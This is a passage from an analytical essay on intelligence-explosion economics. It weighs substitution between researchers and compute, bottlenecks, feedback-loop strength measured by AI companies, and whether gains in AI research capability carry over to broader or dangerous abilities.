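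This is a good objection to anyone who puts hardware capacity into an equation and calls it intelligence. But the linear gains in chess and Go are in Elo ratings, so they represent exponential gains in playing strength. The objection also has less force against the efficiency model, which counts how many AI researchers a company can run rather than how intelligent they are. How much the extra researchers achieve depends partly on what else their work requires.

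### Complements and substitutes

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest cannot. If the algorithm takes ten hours, the part that can't go faster still takes one hour, so the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. He infers that a single process that is hard to speed up could delay self-improvement as a whole.

An algorithm has to run all its steps, but a research team can sometimes do more of one kind of work to make up for less of another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, a firm minimising its costs cuts its relative use of that input by σ per cent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, as with left and right shoes, more of one input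 is useless without more of the other.

For AI research, the most disputed pair of inputs is research labour and the computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's reply to the bottleneck objection, quotes Epoch AI's warning that if the two are complements, a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy.

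Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply an estimate. They combine computing power K and research labour L into research effort F with a standard formula:

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ says how much computing power counts. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table keeps K at 1, gives the two inputs equal weight, and adds researchers:

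| Research labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The parameter σ measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. If computing power stays fixed, having a thousand times as many researchers at most doubles what they achieve when σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by 266 when σ is 2.

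The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and efficiency can explode only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

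### Can research labour replace experiments?

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the more easily a company could substitute one for the other, the more computing power per employee it should have bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

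The calculation gave opposite answers depending on how the second input was measured. When it was measured as plain computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace it. When it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

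The answers differ because the largest models kept growing. If the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which looks like substitution of computing for labor if computing got cheaper relative to wages, but like a lack of alternatives if experiments got more expensive.

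We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes over time. But keeping the ratio fixed means assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

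They also see a sign that the first version may be wrong. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. That test is hard to interpret, though, because they calculated research computing from training computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

The second version may still describe the more relevant worry. In a software intelligence explosion, the computing power for experiments and for training stays fixed, so the number of full-scale experiments does too. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion. However, if researchers can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat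 this ability to extrapolate as constant, but AI researchers might get better at it, which would ease the bottleneck.

A value of σ that fitted the last decade might not fit the next one. Whitfill says in an online comment that if σ fell over time, an explosion could begin and then fizzle when σ dropped below 1. Estimates below 1 can also understate future progress. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited computing power would at most double what a given number of researchers achieve. Someone who fitted that formula in the days of punched cards would probably have badly underestimated what modern computers could do for research.

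### Capability and efficiency as separate margins

Research labour may also be too varied to count as one input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. On that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a mediocre AI system.

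Tadepalli replaces the single amount of research labour with a large set of tasks, all of which the research needs. AI can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. AI progress can raise capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, or efficiency, the output that AI gets from a unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks are complements, and his central value for σ is 0.61.

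If α is the share of tasks that AI can do and L is the number of human researchers, research capacity can never exceed:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the ceiling with unlimited AI labour. At σ = 0.61 the exponent is about −2.56. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times what the people could do alone. With 90 per cent automated, it is 10^2.56, or about 366 times.

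Thorstad's algorithm could run at most ten times faster when nine-tenths of its work was sped up. Tadepalli's formula also gives ten if σ is zero. In the formula, the ten comes from moving all the people to the tenth of the work that still needs them, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much attention. The rest of the 366 comes from substitution, because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage on the others.

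With a limited amount of AI labour, capacity is lower. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for capacity with σ at 0.61, and counts AI labour in equivalents of the human workforce:

| AI labour | Capacity, 50% automated | Capacity, 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

In the 50 per cent column, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 units adds very little capacity, because people can't keep up with the tasks that only they can do. In the top row, greater capability soon stops helping, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. With 10 units of AI labour and one of human labour, capacity can't exceed 11 even if AI learns to do 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

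An explosion in this model therefore needs both margins to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli defines a rate of return for each. The efficiency return is r, applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates in the long run.

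### Tadepalli's estimates

The efficiency return is the easier one to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research labour by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. So doubling research labour makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon to measure capability. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people were still needed for half the work, one doubling would reduce that share to 20 per cent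 and the next to about 8 per cent. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and leaves out the part due to more computing power. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
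|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs only in the draws where both returns exceed 1, which make up 49 per cent of the total. Tadepalli says this figure describes the ranges he chose, not the probability of an explosion, which the data are too noisy to estimate precisely. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws.

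Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency improves. Tadepalli combined four estimates. In one, the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which includes only algorithmic improvements that work equally well at every scale, puts the gains at about 9 per cent a year. Used alone, the first would give an efficiency return of about 1.4, and the second about 0.1. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

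The central estimate of the capability return stays above 1 even if σ is zero. The return is proportional to 1/(1 − σ), so setting σ to zero lowers the estimate from 3.45 to about 1.35. Even if more work on some tasks could never make up for a shortage on others, AI might take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Tadepalli's estimate assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of length. It replaces one scalar, the total amount of research labour, with another, the time each task takes people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of strange intelligence gives us a reason to doubt this ranking. Choosing which of two ideas to pursue might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a system that can write code for a week. If a few short tasks like this stayed out of reach, a longer horizon would no longer reduce the human share of the work as the estimate requires.

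The model also has a single level of technology that drives both margins. This level has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't matter because it cancels out of both returns. A critic who thinks "twice as much AI technology" is meaningless can still accept the comparison between growth in efficiency and growth in research effort.

Other limitations are more serious. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and he says the model leaves out experiments, potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. If the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu is right, fixed computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion even in draws where both returns are well above 1. Tadepalli also assumes that people always remain necessary for some tasks, so the model can't show what would happen after full automation. And it treats an AI system with better research judgement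 than any human as only more efficient at that task, so a milder form of his own objection about the students and Radford applies to his model.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues consider a bottleneck inside the software itself. Suppose that an AI system runs two algorithms to produce each answer, that each uses one unit of computing power, and that AI researchers can improve only the second. Each answer initially takes 2 units. A tenfold improvement in the second algorithm reduces this to 1.1 units, and a hundredfold improvement reduces it to 1.01. Overall efficiency can at most double, however good the second algorithm becomes, because the first still uses one unit.

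At first the feedback might be strong enough to accelerate progress. The second algorithm initially accounts for half the cost, so a 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold improvement, another 1 per cent improvement adds only about 0.09 per cent, and after a hundredfold improvement about 0.01 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Someone who measured the feedback during the spurt could wrongly conclude that it would last.

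A low ceiling can have the same effect. If the programs that carry out basic operations on a chip already run at half the maximum possible speed, researchers can make them at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute. Researchers can quickly test whether a change makes a model run faster without altering its answers, but testing a new network design may require training a large model. So AI could produce a burst of progress in running models efficiently while the search for better designs continued at nearly its old pace.

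The stall need not be permanent. Once the second algorithm uses almost no resources, nearly all the remaining gains are in the first, so researchers have a strong reason to work on it. If AI then becomes useful there too, progress can speed up again. Companies can also earn money from better models and spend it on more chips and data, which relaxes some bottlenecks, though more slowly than software can improve. Progress could therefore come in bursts, and whether they add up to an explosion would depend on how long the pauses between them last.

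### How long one turn of the loop takes

Time can be a bottleneck even when nothing else is. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn raises ability. A loop that doubles ability with each one-second turn has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it with each two-second turn, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long.

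For singular growth, the rounds of improvement have to shrink towards zero length, and Ord proves that they must shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example, there is a singularity even if each round adds the same fixed amount.

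Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades to develop, and a better method for the main phase of training could take months. The fastest self-improvement loops are also likely to be among the narrowest. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so Ord expects a loop that changes nothing else to run out of improvements quickly.

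Suppose that each round makes AI 20 per cent better at research, that the first round takes a year, and that each later round is 10 per cent shorter. With no limit on how short a round can be, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after about 24, a little over nine years from the start. By then AI is about 80 times better at research than at the start, and it then improves by 20 per cent a month, or about ninefold a year.

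This growth is exponential, so it isn't an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense. But the last phase has twelve rounds of progress a year instead of one, which is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by compressing years into months. Ord thinks a path like this is plausible, where progress accelerates, then grows at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally plateaus.

In Tadepalli's equations, every improvement feeds back immediately, so his conditions for lasting acceleration are also conditions for a singularity. If each generation took some minimum time, there would be no singularity, even with both returns above 1. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

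### When does one lagging ability matter?

If AI research needs several abilities, a system can't cause an intelligence explosion by improving only one of them, unless that one can replace the others. An argument therefore can't go directly from superhuman coding, for example, to runaway progress. The abilities can still improve at different rates. The slowest one limits overall progress, but if even that one is accelerating, overall progress accelerates too. Under Tadepalli's condition, for example, capability can improve much faster than efficiency as long as both returns are above 1.

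An ability that AI never acquires is a bigger obstacle. If people remain necessary for 5 per cent of research tasks forever, singular growth is impossible in Tadepalli's model, because capacity has a permanent ceiling. The ceiling is 20 times the human-only level if σ is zero and about 2,170 times if σ is 0.61. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6, progress at any given level of efficiency could be at most about 6 times as fast as with people alone in the first case and about 100 times in the second.

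In the second case, a great deal of progress could happen before the missing 5 per cent mattered. The real speed-up would be smaller than the ceiling, because ideas would still get harder to find and the ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour. But to rule out even the looser kind of explosion, a critic has to show that AI lacks an ability research can't do without, and that plentiful work of other kinds is a poor replacement for it.

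The number of abilities matters less than how well they substitute for one another, and nobody has measured that for the tasks within AI research. Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. Companies could learn more by automating one research job at a time and recording how much faster the whole project goes. If one job speeds up a lot but the project hardly does, the remaining work is a bottleneck.

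## Measurements of the feedback loop in AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how much a gain in capability raises research output, and how much the added research raises capability. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a rough calculation and conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power, but that it is getting stronger.

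### A threshold of 15 per cent a point

They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

They calculate the returns to research, r, from two growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and that research effort does too, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Since the two rates are equal, r is 1.

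Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's single score per model. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computation, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computation. These are points on the published index, which are much smaller than the units in Ho and colleagues' paper. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation, because a company that needs half as much computation can train as if it had twice as many computers.

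The remaining number is how much one ECI point adds to research effort. The product exceeds 1 only if this number is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, compounded continuously, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate when r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

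Nobody has published that figure, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from past data. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that AI had raised their output about fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold, and progress would slow if nothing else grew. A rate of 15 per cent would have raised research effort more than ninefold over the 16 points.

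The match between the two figures is loose, because the survey was about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The result also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and if research effort still triples every year, these give quite different thresholds:

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main phase of training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
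| 3-fold (main phase of training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how large the share is.

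### Did output really rise fourfold?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the survey. In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

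People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, mentions that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about such speedups.

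Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two things a "fourfold" productivity gain can mean. The first is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The second, more demanding meaning is that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. If a researcher who used to draw one chart a week by hand now has an AI system draw 40, drawing them all by hand would take 40 times as long, but the researcher never needed that many. In April 2026, Redwood Research's best guess for the gain in the second sense was only about 1.55-fold.

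The METR researcher Kwa (2026) reaches a higher figure by starting from code output. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, research output is then proportional to the square root of code output, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research.

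He then varies σ, in this case between code and other research work:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes because researchers can move their time between tasks. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time on it, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code, and the hours saved go into other research. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa rules out the first row because he thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers code for only 3.5 per cent of their time. If σ were zero, code output could at most have doubled.

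The calculation assumes that new code is as valuable as old code, which is doubtful. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa gets a figure close to 2 after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. People also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some may write code because it has become more fun. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

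### From faster researchers to faster research

Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research suggests that the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to:

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power held constant, the different estimates give:

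| Source | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.5% |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.66 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's survey | 4 | 2.14 | 4.9% |

All three are far below 15 per cent. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for researchers, but even 0.7 would raise the survey's figure to only about 6 per cent.

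These estimates fit reasonably well with Anthropic's assessment. In a passage Kwa quotes, the company's report on Mythos Preview says the speed-up is "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. It adds that AI mostly speeds up engineering and does less for research judgement. Overall progress comes partly from training on more computers, which faster researchers don't provide. Allowing for this, Redwood Research calculates that researchers would have to work about 5.3 times faster to double the overall pace of progress.

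Anthropic gave a much higher figure, saying that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or a fortyfold uplift if its survey was right. On Redwood Research's formula, researchers who worked 40 times faster would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Redwood Research therefore doubts either Anthropic's model or the idea that its survey measured this kind of speed-up.

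But a doubling of the pace is a different test from the 15 per cent threshold, because it measures the total speed-up so far, while the threshold concerns how much the next gain in capability will add. A company could double its pace once and get little from later models. Another could have made research only 1.5 times as fast in total, but if all of the speed-up came from the last two ECI points, each point would have added 22 per cent.

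### Why the return may be rising

The 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points, and early models may have contributed much less than later ones. If output rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points and reached fourfold after 16, the first eight would have added about 2 per cent each and the last eight about 16 per cent each, which is roughly at the threshold.

According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Cunningham and colleagues report that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet but that newer systems are probably getting close.

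A second method that Cunningham and colleagues propose gives a reason to expect this. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that with each extra ECI point, the same computing power provides about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. How much this adds to research as a whole depends on how much of the work AI labour does. If companies spend efficiently, its share of the research budget is a fair guide. A company would reach the threshold by spending about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the gain per point is 30 per cent, or almost the whole budget if the gain is 15 per cent.

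No company publishes that share. But if it is rising as quickly as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, each ECI point should now add more to research than it did a year ago, even if points are no harder or easier to gain.

### Does the calculation need a single number for capability?

The ECI is the kind of one-number scale that critics such as Davis and Kelly object to, but the size of its unit doesn't affect this comparison because it cancels out. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, the same gain in efficiency would bring 13 points instead of 6.5, and the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent a point. The fourfold increase would be spread over 32 points and come to about 4 per cent a point, which would fall short of the threshold by the same proportion as before.

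A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every ECI point as equally useful for research. If one model gains four points by getting better at reading images and another gains four by getting better at long programming tasks, the second will probably help AI researchers more. Multiplying the two responses would therefore overstate the feedback if the past increase in output came mainly from training on programming, while better algorithms raise scores mainly on other benchmarks.

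In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues replace general capability with the narrow abilities that help to improve AI algorithms. They use the ECI only as a stand-in for those abilities, because data exist for it. A company would not need an index if it could measure how much its research effort rises each time efficiency doubles. The feedback therefore does not depend on a single number, although the calculation does because of the data available.

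### Volume, delegation and skill

The companies' own figures cover quite different things. Anthropic's come from its June publication and an index it released in September, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. OpenAI's come from its *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote (Anthropic) | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Volume of code |
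| Code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic) | 1 in 2024, as the baseline | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Volume of code |
| Agent workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Amount of agent activity |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Delegation |
| Speed-up of a small training program (Anthropic) | About 3, May 2025 | About 52, April 2026 | Skill at optimisation |
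| Next steps judged better than the researcher's (Anthropic) | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Research judgement |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code volume almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It has also found that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Code waiting for review adds to the volume but does not yet contribute to research.

OpenAI reports its agents' running time in workdays of eight hours each. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a workday. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal.

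OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required human intervention at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

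Anthropic's September index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The company judged this from internal messages and documents. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, meaning that Claude could do large parts of a task under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. Chan and colleagues write that the share of work Claude leads began its rise to 26 per cent in March, not February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

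A rising share suggests that people trust Claude with more work, which is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time, and the rest took as long as before and couldn't be avoided, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up much of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervising takes time.

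The training-program test is a better measure of skill, because every model gets the same starting code and the same goal. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a score of 52 doesn't mean real training runs go 52 times faster. People set the goal in advance, so the test doesn't measure the ability to choose what to work on.

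The next-step test tries to measure that choice. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what came before, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, but this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because the researcher had chosen badly at all these moments. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, though it comes to only about 17 moments.

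Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97 per cent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran the experiments themselves, which makes this the closest of Anthropic's examples to real research. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

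Models do worse when the goal is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps research. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal computing power, and compare their progress. Kwa says that METR could not run a trial of AI against no AI because developers were too reluctant to work without it, but they might accept a slightly older model. If the two models were five ECI points apart and each point added 15 per cent to research output, the teams with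 the newer one would get about twice as much done.

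## Whether gains in AI research spread to other dangerous abilities

Even if such a trial showed that each new model speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, a system that could only find ever faster ways to train neural networks would pose little direct threat. The danger comes if the gains spread to abilities such as breaking into computers, designing weapons or manipulating people.

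Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules out this gap. But an argument about skill at AI research needs a further premise, that gains in this skill also improve other abilities, just as Chalmers needed increases in G to lead to increases in H. The premise may be true of some abilities and false of others. For example, breaking into a computer is largely a matter of programming, but talking someone into a bad decision is not.

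### One ability inside the loop

Cunningham and colleagues model the problem with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability, C₁, is the ability to improve AI algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, is the ability to produce things of economic value. Better algorithms raise both, but only C₁ helps find the next improvement.

Let E, the strength of the loop, be the percentage by which dA/dt rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. E includes both the direct effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones and the effect through C₁. It acts like the exponent p in the growth equation, so algorithms accelerate if E is above 1. Broad capability does not affect E.

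How fast C₂ grows depends on how fast A grows and on how much of that growth gets through:

growth rate of C₂ = pass-through × growth rate of A

The pass-through is the percentage rise in C₂ from a 1 per cent rise in A, and it can change as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "superelasticity" for the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 per cent. Call it S. Each 1 per cent rise in A changes the growth rate of A by about E − 1 per cent and the pass-through by about S per cent, so the growth of broad capability speeds up only if:

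E + S > 1

If E is 1.2 and S is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, and growth accelerates in algorithms but not in broad capability. The table starts with both growing at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is close to the threefold yearly growth in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Year | A | Growth rate of A | Pass-through | Growth rate of C₂ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
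| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 158% | 0.50 | 79% | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 251% | 0.25 | 63% | 12 |
| 3.7 | 1,000 | 398% | 0.13 | 50% | 18 |
| 4.7 | 1,000,000 | 1,585% | 0.016 | 25% | 27 |

Efficiency grows past every finite level before year five, but broad capability stays below 29 times its starting level. If broad capability had kept growing at its initial rate, it would have reached 148 times that level by year five.

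If S is −0.1 instead, the sum is 1.1, so broad capability accelerates. It still approaches a ceiling because the pass-through keeps falling, but the ceiling is about 22,000 times the starting level. So we can use the condition to check whether growth speeds up, but we need the actual numbers to work out how much capability grows in total.

Even in the first case, broad capability rises more than fivefold in under two years, which might be enough to cause trouble. If a one-off jump in the pace of research made algorithms improve ten times faster and the pass-through stayed the same, broad capability would also grow ten times faster, whatever the value of S later turned out to be.

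A narrow acceleration could also be dangerous. C₂ is about economic value, and a program that breaks into hospital computers is dangerous but has very little economic value. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification, and they think a narrow acceleration might extend to easily checked tasks in general, including much of mathematics and programming. AI could then improve quickly at a good deal of hacking even if S is well below zero for the economy as a whole.

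### Is the superelasticity close to zero?

Cunningham and colleagues guess that the pass-through is constant, which would make S zero. Their evidence is that the ECI has risen by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of training computation, over many orders of magnitude. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

This is evidence about the ECI, not about broad capability. Many of the index's benchmarks test mathematics, programming and written knowledge, so the index could rise steadily even if gains in AI research carried over less and less to persuasion or laboratory work.

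The step from computation to algorithms is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which T is training computation and capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. The pass-through drops from 1 to 0. A software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed, so it could run into this problem directly. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. With fixed hardware, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

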